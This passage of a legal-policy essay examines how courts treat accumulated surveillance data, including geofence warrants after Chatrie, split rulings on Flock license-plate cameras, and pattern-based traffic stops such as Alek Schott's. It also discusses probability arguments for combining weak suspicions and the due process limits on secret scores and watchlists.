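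The government also argued that the third-party doctrine applied because users had to turn on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. The Court answered that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, sometimes warning that their phones would not work correctly without it. More broadly, it held that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones.

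A search under a valid warrant is lawful, but the justices did not decide whether this warrant was valid. They left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step rested on probable cause and described its target precisely enough. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps invalid because officers, rather than a magistrate, chose whose movements and names to see. Chatrie may gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. They will almost certainly do so here, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

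The unanswered question matters for pattern software, which also starts without a suspect. If a court treated a scan of everyone's records as a search, the agency would normally need probable cause first, but agencies run these scans because they do not yet suspect anyone in particular.

### Gorsuch and the dissenters

Justice Gorsuch agreed that police had carried out a search but would drop the expectation-of-privacy test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade someone's privacy when an officer following that person for two hours would not. He considered the records Chatrie's own property because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them, so police had searched his "effects", which the Amendment protects. This approach gives strong protection to a phone user's diary but much less to a driver, because he does not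 own a city's photograph of his car.

Justice Alito, in dissent, thought the Court should not have taken the case, because the good-faith rule would decide it anyway and Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025. He also argued that the facts were very different from Carpenter's, because police had asked for two hours of data instead of a week or more, the area centred on a public place, and users had chosen the service. He saw no principled distinction between location data and bank records, which can reveal a person's donations, doctors and favourite bars. Justice Thomas joined only Alito's objection to hearing the case. Justice Barrett accepted Carpenter but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

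Alito's comparison with bank records is the dissent's best point, and the majority did little to answer it. It could be a reason to protect less location data or more financial data.

### Whether Chatrie ends the mosaic theory

Stevens & Lee suggests that the ruling "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory, because a court that protects two hours of data doesn't need to count how many days of data police collected. This is right for phone location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of the Starbucks app, which collects customers' precise locations. If police demanded an hour of those records, a defence lawyer would not have to argue that they were part of a larger picture.

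Other records are different, because the law still treats each piece as unprotected:

| Record | Is a single piece protected? | Does a mosaic argument still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone location that police demand from a company | Yes, under Chatrie | No |
| Plate readings on public roads | Generally not, under Knotts | Yes, and courts disagree |
| Payments in bank records | Not under the 1976 ruling | Yes |
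| Public posts | No, because the person published them | Yes |
| Phone location that police buy | Unsettled | Yes, if courts treat buying differently from demanding |

The majority did not overrule Knotts, but said that the public roads had been crucial to that decision, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. It also left the bank ruling in place, so anyone challenging the Homeland Security teams that look for suspicious payments must persuade a court either that the doctrine no longer fits modern payments or that a long run of payments differs from a single cheque. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, encourages lawyers to test the ruling against other kinds of surveillance.

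Purchased data raises a separate problem because data brokers sell it willingly, whereas Google handed over Chatrie's records under a court order. An agency can argue that it did only what any customer could do, and the person in the data can reply that she never agreed to sell her movements to the police. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the government may still buy personal data after Chatrie.

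The theory may also survive in another form. According to Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges* (2026), Kerr thinks Chatrie moved the question from what police learned to what their technology can do. A judge who follows this reading still considers accumulation, but looks at the database officers could search instead of the records they took from it. One query could then be a search even if it returned a single photograph. John Wrench, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which represents people in cases against the government, argues that the Court now applies the privacy test in light of founding-era principles, so older rulings extend to new technology only where their reasoning fits. His article is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wrench on Chatrie and the Roberts Court’s New Katz* (2026). If he is right, Knotts may not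 cover a national camera network just because its cameras point at public roads.

### Plate readers in court

Trial judges reached opposite results in 2026:

| Case | What police used | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, Virginia, January | A city network of 176 cameras | No search |
| *United States v. Riley*, California, September | Four photographs from each of two cities | No search |
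| Melissa Kyle's case, Oklahoma, October | More than 50 sightings in a month, across several states | Search |
| A defendant accused of transporting a minor, Alabama, November | A database query for his car | No search |

In Norfolk, two drivers whom police had not accused of anything sued over the city's whole camera programme. The judge ruled for the city because its cameras did not capture all of a person's movements, as the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) explains. He warned that the cameras could violate people's rights in future, according to WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk’s Flock surveillance cameras don’t invade people’s privacy* (2026). The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where EPIC (2026) argued in a brief that police can combine the plate data with other records to infer who people are. That court must now follow Chatrie as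 well as its own Baltimore ruling, which also involved an incomplete record that police could fill in from other sources.

In Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), Kerr wrote that *Riley* was the first ruling after *Chatrie* that he knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had searched the cameras of Culver City and Carson. The judge found that a handful of photographs could not reveal the defendant's complete routes or his private life. This reasoning fits *Carpenter* well but *Chatrie* less well, since the Supreme Court had just refused in *Chatrie* to let the result depend on how much police obtained.

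The Oklahoma case is much closer to accumulated suspicion. Judge Sara Hill found that a sheriff's deputy looked up Kyle's car "for no apparent reason" other than its California plate. The lookup gave him a month of the car's movements. R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) reports that he traced her from Missouri through Oklahoma towards the California-Arizona border and back, and that the search of her SUV turned up 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence and called the system a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance. The deputy had guessed correctly about the drugs, but the justices repeated in Chatrie that what a search finds cannot make it lawful.

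*Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning in late November. Relying on Knotts, he said that the cameras capture a car only at the moment its driver passes one. He wrote that a court must not speculate about what Flock's system may become. He was right that judges should decide on present facts, but Flock's network is already national. A driver also has little choice about passing a camera if police have put one on every main road out of town.

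Higher courts will have to resolve this. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Lewis, heard arguments on the question in July, and the Fifth Circuit heard a similar case in early October. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) reads the recent federal and state cases as turning against warrantless use. Flock says that Hill's ruling conflicts with the great majority of other rulings and expects an appeals court to overturn it. A lawsuit over Wichita's cameras relies on the Kansas constitution, according to Reason's *Kansas lawsuit* (2026), so drivers there could win even if the federal courts side with the police.

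Kerr expects courts to treat either all lookups of license plates recorded on public roads as searches or none. In a lecture that Stanford Law School published as *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), he says that either rule would be coherent but that any rule in between works badly. If the rule depended on the number of cameras, towns would install just fewer than the limit. If combining data from several cameras could count as a search, courts would struggle to say when it did, because good detectives have always connected facts.

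He is probably right about judges, who have to justify the number they choose. Legislators can simply pick one, such as the number of days of plate data that police may search without a warrant. Some people who work with police would go further. Wheeler (2026), who regularly advises police departments, argues for a warrant requirement in *License Plate Reader Searches Should Require a Warrant*. He also served as an expert witness for the Norfolk drivers.

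According to Legal Theory Blog's *Peikoff on ALPR Retention, Property, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Amy Peikoff places the wrong at an earlier stage than any of these judges do, in making and keeping the archive at all, whatever it later reveals. Courts would then not need to count sightings. Her approach would also cover software that scans every car without an officer typing in a plate, which none of these four rulings squarely addresses. But courts would have to hold that storing a photograph police could lawfully take is a search, which would be a large departure from Knotts.

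Until the appeals courts rule, a company's settings may affect whether a judge finds that a search occurred. Flock's new default of keeping sightings for seven days would have cut the deputy's month of sightings to a week, at least from cameras that use it. A judge who looks at what the system can do might then see a much weaker tool, although Flock could lengthen the period again.

### Learning too much and concluding too much

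Judges who apply the mosaic theory ask whether the government has learned too much about a person. Accumulated suspicion is the separate problem of concluding more about a person than the evidence supports, and either problem can occur without the other.

In October 2025 a Dodge Durango travelling at more than 100 miles an hour hit two vehicles on a Florida motorway and killed three people, and the driver fled. R Street Institute recounts how investigators searched Flock's network and found a black Durango nearby that belonged to Lindsey Isaacs, who was 23. Prosecutors charged her with eight felonies, and she spent 13 days in jail before a second team of investigators noticed that her car was undamaged. The mosaic theory would not have helped her, because police had learned almost nothing private about her. By contrast, the activists who sued in Baltimore objected that police could reconstruct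 where they had been, and their case did not depend on anyone having drawn a false conclusion about them.

More data can clear innocent people of suspicion while intruding further on their privacy. An officer doubted the driver Grace Knowles because his cameras had not seen her in New Orleans, and more cameras in the city would have helped her that afternoon. Hospital records and phone messages would quickly explain why a woman travels to the border to visit her sick mother, but an agency that held them would know far more about her family than it needs to know. A record of the checks that found nothing protects innocent people from a misleading count of hits, but if the agency stores the time and place of each check, the record also shows where those people go.

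The remedies can conflict, because a privacy lawyer may want the agency to delete a client's ordinary trips, while a defence lawyer may need them to show that the suspicious ones were rare. An agency can reduce the conflict by keeping counts, such as 17 hits in 520 checks of a car, and deleting the location of each check without a hit. The counts are enough to correct for how often the car was checked, but not to show that all 17 hits came from visits to the same house. So the agency would still have to keep the details of the hits, and the driver would need some way to see them.

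## Deciding what an accumulated record may justify

Police can hold a record lawfully and still have no right to act on it, because each step they take against a person has its own legal standard. Judges developed the standards for stops in cases where an officer had watched someone for a few minutes or days, long before software could pick a few odd facts out of years of data.

### Innocent facts that add up

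American courts have long allowed lawful acts to add up to reasonable suspicion. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court first approved brief stops on less than probable cause. A Cleveland detective had watched two men walk past the same shop about a dozen times, peer through the window and confer. Each act was lawful, but the Court held that together they gave the detective good reason to stop the men.

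*United States v. Sokolow* (1989) is closer to pattern software. Drug agents at Honolulu airport knew six things about Andrew Sokolow. He had paid $2,100 for two tickets from a roll of $20 bills. He was travelling under a name that didn't match the listing for his phone number. He had flown to Miami, a source city for drugs, and stayed only 48 hours, although the round trip takes 20 hours of flying. He looked nervous, and he had checked no luggage. The agents stopped him and found about a kilogram of cocaine. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that these facts together amounted to reasonable suspicion, though it accepted that each was consistent with innocent travel. It told judges to consider "the degree of suspicion that attaches to particular types of noncriminal acts", which is close to telling them to estimate each act's likelihood ratio.

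*United States v. Arvizu* (2002) concerned a Border Patrol agent in Arizona who stopped a minivan on a back road that smugglers used to avoid a checkpoint. The driver had slowed sharply and sat stiffly as he passed, and the children's knees were high, as if their feet were resting on cargo. The agent found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. An appeals court considered the ten facts behind the stop one at a time and gave seven of them no weight. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a "divide-and-conquer analysis".

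The Court is right that weak signals can combine into strong evidence. A judge who dismissed every weak signal with an innocent explanation would also have to dismiss a DNA match, because many people share each individual marker. But *Arvizu* does not require a judge to give weight to a fact that is just as common among innocent drivers as guilty ones, or to treat two facts with the same cause as separate evidence. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), agents had stopped a man who flew in from Fort Lauderdale early in the morning with only a shoulder bag. The Court found no reasonable suspicion, because most of what the agents relied on would describe a very large number of innocent travellers.

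### One officer and one occasion

In all these cases, the officers had only a small number of facts from which to pick out the odd ones. If each of the six facts about Sokolow were true of 1 innocent passenger in 10, and the facts were independent, all six would be true of an innocent passenger on about one trip in a million. These assumptions favor the agents, and the facts weren't quite independent, since people on short trips seldom check luggage.

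Suppose that software holds 60 facts about each passenger, that each fact looks odd for 1 innocent passenger in 10, and that the software reports only the odd ones. Innocent passengers will have six odd facts on average, and 56% will have at least six. An officer who lists six of them in court will sound much like the agents in *Sokolow*, and the judge will not hear about the other 54 unless someone asks.

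Justice Marshall described a version of this problem in his dissent in *Sokolow*. Agents in other cases had found it suspicious that a passenger left the plane first, last or in the middle, and had cited both one-way and round-trip tickets as grounds for suspicion. An agent could find such grounds only for the few travellers he noticed, but software can find them for everyone.

The ordinary facts matter because *Arvizu* requires judges to look at the whole picture. If cameras have recorded a car 500 times and six of the sightings look odd, the whole picture includes the other 494. *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) gives defence lawyers some support for this argument. An officer ran a truck's plate, learned that its owner's licence was revoked and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Court upheld the stop because the owner of a car is often its driver, but added that further facts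 might dispel the suspicion, such as a driver obviously much younger than the owner. A police force that has a driver's ordinary trips on file should not be able to leave them out.

The age of the evidence matters too. Everything the agents knew about Sokolow concerned the journey he was still making. A cash withdrawal from two years ago is very weak evidence about what is in a car today, even if it is good evidence that something was wrong at the time.

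*Arvizu* also allowed officers to rely on their training and experience, and an agency might ask courts to trust its software in the same way. *Florida v. Harris* (2013) suggests a fair condition for that trust. The Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can supply probable cause if the dog has done well in controlled tests, and that the defendant must have a chance to challenge that evidence. The equivalent test for software is a silent trial, and CBP has not published one.

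### Acting on what someone else knows

In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police in Ohio had circulated a flyer saying that they wanted Thomas Hensley in connection with a robbery, and police in Kentucky stopped him because of it. The Supreme Court held that officers may stop someone based on another department's flyer, even if they don't know the reasons behind it, as long as the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion.

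When software flags a driver, a court applying *Hensley* has to look for a person who had reasons for the suspicion. An analyst who examined the driver's trips may have had them. But if the analyst saw only a score and passed it on, nobody had specific facts in mind, and the suspicion rests on a program whose threshold is secret.

Appeals courts also disagree about whether prosecutors may pool facts that several officers knew separately. Some allow it even if nobody had put the facts together before the stop, while others require the officers to have communicated. Under the looser rule, a prosecutor could defend a stop with anything that any connected agency had on file that day. The stricter rule fits *Terry* better, because the officer is supposed to have the reasons before he acts.

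In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there with a gun. The Court threw out the gun as evidence because a tip must be reliable about the crime, not just about which person the caller means. Plate cameras very reliably record which car was where, and that accuracy can make a tip about smuggling look more reliable than it is.

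### Automated suspicion

Police use of software is least restricted before any stop, when officers choose whom to watch. Joh (2016), in *The New Surveillance Discretion*, calls this choice surveillance discretion and notes that the Fourth Amendment hardly regulates it. In 2011, a federal court in West Virginia found no constitutional bar to police watching or following particular people in high-crime areas. Joh thinks lawyers paid little attention to this power because they assumed police ought to have it and because the cost of following people limited its use. Software removes the second reason, and suspects can now "emerge from the data".

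Joh also notes that the software need not explain the correlations it finds. If drivers who follow a certain route are smugglers unusually often, police can treat that as reason enough to look harder at the next driver who takes it. Some of the people police look at and dismiss may stay on a watch list. Joh proposes new kinds of police accountability, since the constitutional standards apply only later.

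There is a serious argument for leaving this stage alone. Kerr, in a passage that Joh cites, observes that repeated steps that are not searches are an essential way for police to build probable cause. Jane Bambauer, another law professor, argues that barring police from all outside records until they have probable cause would frustrate too many investigations. She would require a warrant when police search data about a chosen suspect, but not when they start from a crime and look for who did it. Under her rule, police could search for cars near a robbery without a warrant. Software that looks for odd drivers starts with neither a suspect nor a crime, so it does not fit well in the category that needs no warrant.

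Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, applied the argument to police stops. He wrote that the reasonable suspicion doctrine grew up around small data, meaning the few facts an officer could observe about a stranger on the street. Because the officer knew nothing else about him, the stranger had to do something suspicious before he could be stopped. An officer who can identify the stranger and look up his arrests, friends and purchases can add enough background to an ordinary act to meet the standard, so it stops protecting people with long records. Ferguson also saw a benefit, because the same data can clear someone. He wanted courts to demand more when suspicion rests on data, including a close link between the data and the crime police suspect at that moment.

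Bambauer's article *Hassle* (2015) adds a number that courts usually ignore. Hassle is the chance that an innocent person will experience a stop or search. It is the false positive rate of the stops themselves, and a good hit rate can hide a very large amount of it:

| | Drug couriers | People carrying a little cannabis |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people among 1,000,000 | 100 | 20,000 |
| People stopped | 250 | 100,000 |
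| Rightly stopped | 50 | 20,000 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of innocent people stopped | 0.02% | 8% |

A judge who looked only at the hit rate would treat the two programmes alike, although the second stops innocent people about 400 times as often. Bambauer would have courts set limits on both the hit rate and hassle, the rate at which a programme stops innocent people. Judges usually see one defendant at a time, and nearly always a guilty one, since innocent people have no evidence to suppress. Courts would therefore know a programme's hassle only if the agency reported it. As with flags, the agency should count stops over the whole period of monitoring and break them down by exposure.

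### Alek Schott's truck

Alek Schott's lawsuit challenged a stop that began with a travel pattern. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), which his lawyers filed in federal court, gives his side in detail and relies on footage from the deputies' body cameras and a camera in his truck.

Schott works for his father's firm, which supplies equipment to pipeline companies. On 15 March 2022 he drove from the Houston area to Carrizo Springs in south Texas for a customer's trial of a power engine, and stayed overnight at a Holiday Inn. The next morning he met a new colleague at the hotel and drove her to the site as part of her training. He dropped her back at her car in the hotel car park, then headed home on Interstate 35, which runs through Bexar County and San Antonio.

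By then someone had reported him as a possible smuggler because of his route, his direction of travel and the woman he had dropped at a hotel, according to WCBM's *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (2026). The tip reached Bexar County deputies through the Northwest Highway WhatsApp group. Deputy Joel Babb said it came from a man he knew only as "Kiki", who he believed worked in Laredo at a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies share intelligence.

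All three signals had one innocent cause, a business trip, so they should have counted roughly as one. If 1 driver in 10,000 on that road was smuggling, even independent signals would have had to raise the odds about 1,100-fold to make it 10% likely that Schott was. Under *Hensley*, the tip could justify a stop only if Kiki, or whoever had told Kiki, had reasonable suspicion. Babb could hardly judge that, since he did not know Kiki's full name.

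Babb pulled out behind Schott at about 11:12, ran his plate twice and stopped him. He said Schott had drifted over the line at the edge of the road. Schott's camera showed the truck staying in its lane, and the truck's lane alarm had not sounded. Babb promised a warning instead of a ticket, patted Schott down and had him sit in the patrol car, where he asked Schott about his job, home, hotel and criminal history. The computer checks turned up nothing. Babb then explained that he belonged to a unit that looked for drug and human smuggling and didn't bother with tickets.

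When Schott refused to let him search the truck, Babb called for a drug dog, which arrived about 20 minutes later. The Supreme Court had held in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) that police may not prolong a finished traffic stop for a dog without reasonable suspicion of another crime. Babb told Schott that "behavioral analysis" had given him reasons. While they waited, he described another driver who had guessed that Babb was not there to catch speeders, and said the remark would "add into a paragraph if I find something on this guy". If officers write up such remarks only when a search finds something, judges will not see the many similar remarks made by innocent drivers, and the recorded ones will seem more telling than they are.

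Reason reports that body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upward and the dog then jumping up against the truck, which the handler recorded as an alert. If he prompted the dog, its alert gave no independent support for the deputies' suspicion. Deputies searched for 40 minutes and found nothing illegal. According to WCBM, they later wrote that they had found traces of drugs, although their cameras showed no such evidence.

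Before he left, Babb told Schott that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". He was speaking loosely, but this is one of the few estimates of how often these searches find something from a person who did them. The deputies needed probable cause, which most judges would take to mean a much higher chance than 1 in 10.

### What the jury decided

Schott complained to the sheriff's office, which told him to sue if he didn't like how it worked. He sued in June 2023, and his lawyers found out about the camera network while preparing the case. The Institute for Justice says the Border Patrol's licence-plate programme would not have become public without the lawsuit.

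On 28 September 2026 the jury took about three hours to find Bexar County liable. It awarded Schott $76, apparently a dollar for each minute in the title of Fox's (2026) commentary, *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*. The county may have to pay far more, because federal law lets people who win such cases recover their legal fees.

Accounts differ on how broad the verdict was. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) describes a finding against a scheme built on mass surveillance, and Koithan's *Federal jury finds Bexar County Sheriff's Flock surveillance-powered traffic stops unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the jury found the programme itself unconstitutional. Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026), published on the police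 news site Police1, gives a more exact account, in which the verdict centred on evidence that the stated traffic offence did not happen and that the stop came from a county policy or custom.

Both parts matter in law. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a real traffic offence makes a stop lawful whatever the officer's motive, so the county would have had a good defence to the stop if Schott had touched the line. A county is liable under federal civil rights law only when its own policy or custom caused the violation, so the verdict faulted the county's practices as well as the deputy's conduct.

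Schott's complaint challenged the stop, the frisk, the delay and the search of his truck, so the jury did not rule on whether collecting plate readings, or searching them for patterns, was itself a search. The verdict also did not settle whether a travel pattern could ever justify a stop. Even without a traffic offence, the stop could have been lawful if the tip had supplied reasonable suspicion, so the verdict counts somewhat against the view that such a tip is enough. But jurors do not explain their reasoning, and their verdict binds no other court. Schott had also asked for an injunction, which only the judge can grant.

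A sheriff who reads the verdict narrowly could therefore keep the cameras and the tips, and tell deputies to wait for a real traffic offence before making a stop. Most drivers will commit one if a patrol car follows them long enough. Preventing this would require a rule about the tips themselves.

### Several doubtful accusations

Stopping someone requires only suspicion, but an agency may want to use a long record to refuse a visa, dismiss an employee or put someone on trial. It then has to decide whether several cases, each too weak to act on, can together be strong enough.

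Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, argued that outside the criminal law they sometimes can. Suppose that three parents who don't know each other report a school bus driver for being drunk on three different days, and that each report is 50% likely to be true. If the reports are independent, the chance that at least one is true is

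1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

A criminal court would acquit him on all three counts, but a head teacher who let him keep driving the bus for the same reasons would be taking a large risk with the children.

The two institutions can reasonably differ because their mistakes have different costs. If D is the harm of acting against an innocent person and H is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one, acting does more good than harm when the probability of guilt is greater than

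D / (D + H)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If punishing an innocent person is therefore ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, punishment is justified only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%. A school that thinks leaving a drunk driver at the wheel is as bad as wrongly moving a sober one to a desk job would move a driver once the probability of drunkenness reached 50%.

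This is sound for the bus driver, but it covers less of an accumulated record than an agency might hope. Each parent accused him of wrongdoing they had personally seen, and none had a reason to copy the others. A trip to the border is not an accusation, and 17 trips in one database are not equivalent to 17 independent witnesses. Wrong decisions outside the criminal law can also do great harm. For an asylum seeker like Cristian Diaz Ortiz, a wrong refusal can be fatal. If D is that large, the threshold should be close to the criminal one, even though the decision is not called a punishment.

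### Convicting someone of an unspecified crime

Alon Harel and Ariel Porat (2009), in *Aggregating Probabilities Across Cases*, applied the reasoning to criminal trials. Suppose a court convicts when guilt is at least 95% likely, and a man faces two unrelated charges, each 90% likely to be true. Courts today would judge the charges separately and acquit him of both. But if the charges are independent, the chance that he is innocent of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so it is 99% likely that he committed at least one. Harel and Porat would allow a court to convict him of one offence without specifying which.

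The proposal to combine probabilities across charges would also help some defendants. A man convicted of ten independent crimes, each 95% likely, has only about a 60% chance of being guilty of all ten, so a court that combines the probabilities should sometimes acquit him of a charge it would now uphold. The proposal is therefore more even-handed than it sounds, and it exposes an oddity in current law, under which someone who is 99% likely to be a criminal can go free while someone who is 95% likely to be one goes to prison.

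The figure of 99% depends on independence. If r is the correlation between the two charges, from 0 to 1, the chance that he is innocent of both is

0.01 + 0.09 × r

When r, the correlation between the two charges, is 0.5, the chance that he committed at least one crime falls to 94.5%, which is too low to convict. If both charges rest on one informant who is either truthful or lying about everything, r is 1 and the second charge doesn't raise the chance that he committed a crime. Charges against one person often share a detective, a database or an earlier suspicion.

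Monitoring makes this mistake easy to commit on a large scale. Suppose software gives each of a driver's trips a 1% chance of being a smuggling run. If the trips were independent, there would be a 95% chance that he had smuggled at least once in 300 trips. But the 1% may mean that 1 in 100 drivers with his habits is a smuggler who carries drugs every time. Then the probability that he has ever smuggled is still 1% after 300 trips, and treating the trips as independent would make him look suspicious just because he crosses the border often.

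Another objection is that the defendant has no specific act to answer. Proof that he was in hospital on a particular Tuesday does not clear him if he is accused of acting on one of several days, without being told which. American courts already resist such accusations. In *Richardson v. United States* (1999), a case about a law against running a continuing drug business, the Supreme Court held that jurors must agree on which violations the defendant committed, not just that he committed enough of them.

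The rules of evidence take a similar approach. Federal Rule 404 generally bars prosecutors from using a defendant's character or earlier acts to argue that he probably committed the crime charged, though it allows earlier acts for other purposes, such as showing a plan or proving identity. Past conduct can be informative, so the rule excludes some useful evidence. But police tend to look first at people they already have on file, so the rule also stops juries from counting the same suspicion twice.

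Courts let separate events support each other when coincidence becomes very hard to believe. In 1915, George Joseph Smith was tried in England for murdering one wife, who had drowned in her bath. The court let the jury hear that two later wives had died the same way. Accidental drownings in a bath are so rare that three were far more likely if Smith was a murderer than if he was innocent. He was also charged with one specific killing, so he knew exactly which death he had to explain. The jury convicted him.

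Finally, a prosecutor with years of records could always find more charges, and 44 independent accusations, each only 10% likely to be true, would make it 99% likely that at least one was true. Courts could use Harel and Porat's idea and avoid this problem by ignoring any charge below a minimum probability, such as 80%. But that minimum would exclude accumulated suspicion altogether, because it consists of signals far below 80%.

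### Matching each consequence to its evidence

The Supreme Court has refused to put percentages on its standards. When C.M.A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, their average estimates were about 30% for reasonable suspicion, 45% for probable cause and 90% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The last column below is a proposal, not a statement of the law. It uses those figures as a rough guide and raises the requirement as the harm to an innocent person grows.

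| Consequence | What American law generally requires now | Evidence it should need (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching someone more closely | Nothing, unless the method is a search | Signals with measured likelihood ratios, a written reason, and a score at which the watching ends |
| Stopping a car because of a pattern | Reasonable suspicion, or any traffic offence | Flags of that kind that prove right about 3 times in 10, a known hassle rate, and a recent fact from outside the record |
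| Refusing a visa, a job or a seat on a plane | Varies widely, and often no fixed standard | Guilt more likely than not, based on specific events, and close to the criminal standard where refusal puts a life at risk; independent accusations may add up |
| Arresting or detaining | Probable cause for an arrest | Probable cause for a named crime, on evidence that would be enough without the score |
| Convicting | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | The same proof of one specific act, with the accumulated record serving only to find evidence |

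Border agents would object most to the second row, since few driving patterns could reach 3 in 10. They could still use a weaker pattern to decide which car to observe, and stop it if they then saw signs of smuggling. The formula also sets a lower threshold for graver dangers. If missing a car bomb were 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 would justify stopping a car. But police would then stop about 10,000 innocent drivers for every bomber, so Bambauer's count would also have to set a limit. Even then, the pattern would justify only a brief stop, because the driver would still be 99.99% likely to be innocent.

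## Giving the person notice and a way to answer

An innocent person can often quickly clear up something software has misread, if someone explains the problem. Grace Knowles had a museum pamphlet with her when an officer doubted her trip to New Orleans, but most people a system flags never learn why. In the United States, their main claim to an explanation comes from the Constitution's Due Process Clauses, which bar the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges first decide whether the government has taken one of these, and then what procedure it owed. Challenges to secret lists usually fail at the first step, so judges never rule on whether the procedure was fair.

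### Weighing the procedure

The test for how much procedure a person should get comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge objected that officials had stopped his disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk; and the burden the safeguard would place on the government, including any damage to its work.

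Eldridge lost, but he had already received far more protection than most flagged people do. Before stopping payments, the agency had to warn him, summarise its evidence, let his representative read the medical reports, and consider any written reply he sent. Afterwards he could ask for a hearing, and if he won, he would receive the payments he had missed.

A rough calculation shows how the three factors interact. Take the imaginary system that flags 9,999 innocent people and 99 drug couriers, and suppose that each flag costs an innocent person a licence worth $2,000. If a summary of the evidence and a right to reply would clear half of the innocent people, they would save about $10 million, and the government would spend about $2 million at $200 a case. The safeguard is worth having unless warning the couriers does more than about $80,000 of damage per courier. Real disputes are mostly about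 how much damage the warning would do, which agencies seldom estimate.

### When a damaged reputation is not enough

In late 1972, police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 merchants a flyer with photographs of "active shoplifters". The flyer included Edward Charles Davis III, a newspaper photographer whom police had arrested for shoplifting the year before. He had pleaded not guilty, and no court had decided the case. A judge dismissed the charge shortly after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor warned him not to get into a similar situation again.

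In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Davis's due process claim. The majority held that reputation, without some more tangible interest such as employment, is neither liberty nor property, and left Davis to sue for defamation under state law. Under the resulting rule, which lower courts call "stigma-plus", a person has a due process claim only if the government damaged his name and also changed his legal rights or status.

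A secret score has an even weaker claim than the flyer, because no merchant ever sees it. What matters is what the score leads to:

| What the score leads to | Has the government taken liberty or property? | The person's best claim |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Generally not | None under the Due Process Clauses |
| A roadside stop or an airport delay | Not for ordinary delays, according to three appeals courts in airport and border cases | An unreasonable search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment |
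| Refusal of a visa | Generally not | Very little |
| Loss of a public benefit, a licence already held or a secure government job | Usually | Notice, the evidence and a chance to reply |
| Detention or deportation from inside the country | Yes | Notice and a hearing |

People who are refused a visa may learn little about why. In 2015 a consular officer refused one to Luis Asencio-Cordero, the Salvadoran husband of the American Sandra Muñoz, and cited only a provision about people likely to break the law. The couple suspected that his tattoos were the reason, and a gang expert wrote that the tattoos were unrelated to gangs. About three years later, during the couple's lawsuit, the government disclosed that it believed he belonged to MS-13. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), five justices held that a citizen has no constitutional liberty interest in her spouse's admission to the country,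 so the late explanation did not violate her rights.

People already in the country have a stronger position. Freedom House's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance* reports that the government altered or revoked the status of more than 1,500 foreign students within about three months in 2025, often with little explanation. The government restored many of these students' status after they went to court.

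Secrecy can also hurt the government in court when a score leads to someone losing a protected job. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim over performance scores that the school district used to help decide whom to dismiss. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so teachers could not check whether their scores were right. The district later settled.

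### Terrorist watchlists

When the Fourth Circuit decided *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* in March 2021, the federal terrorist watchlist held about 1,160,000 people, about 4,600 of them US citizens. Agencies nominate people on reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The centre that runs the list considers signals like those in the newer systems, including travel, associates and financial transactions, and also ethnic or religious affiliations. It received about 113,000 nominations a year and accepted around 99%. An officer who finds a traveller on the list sees identifying details but not the reasons for the listing.

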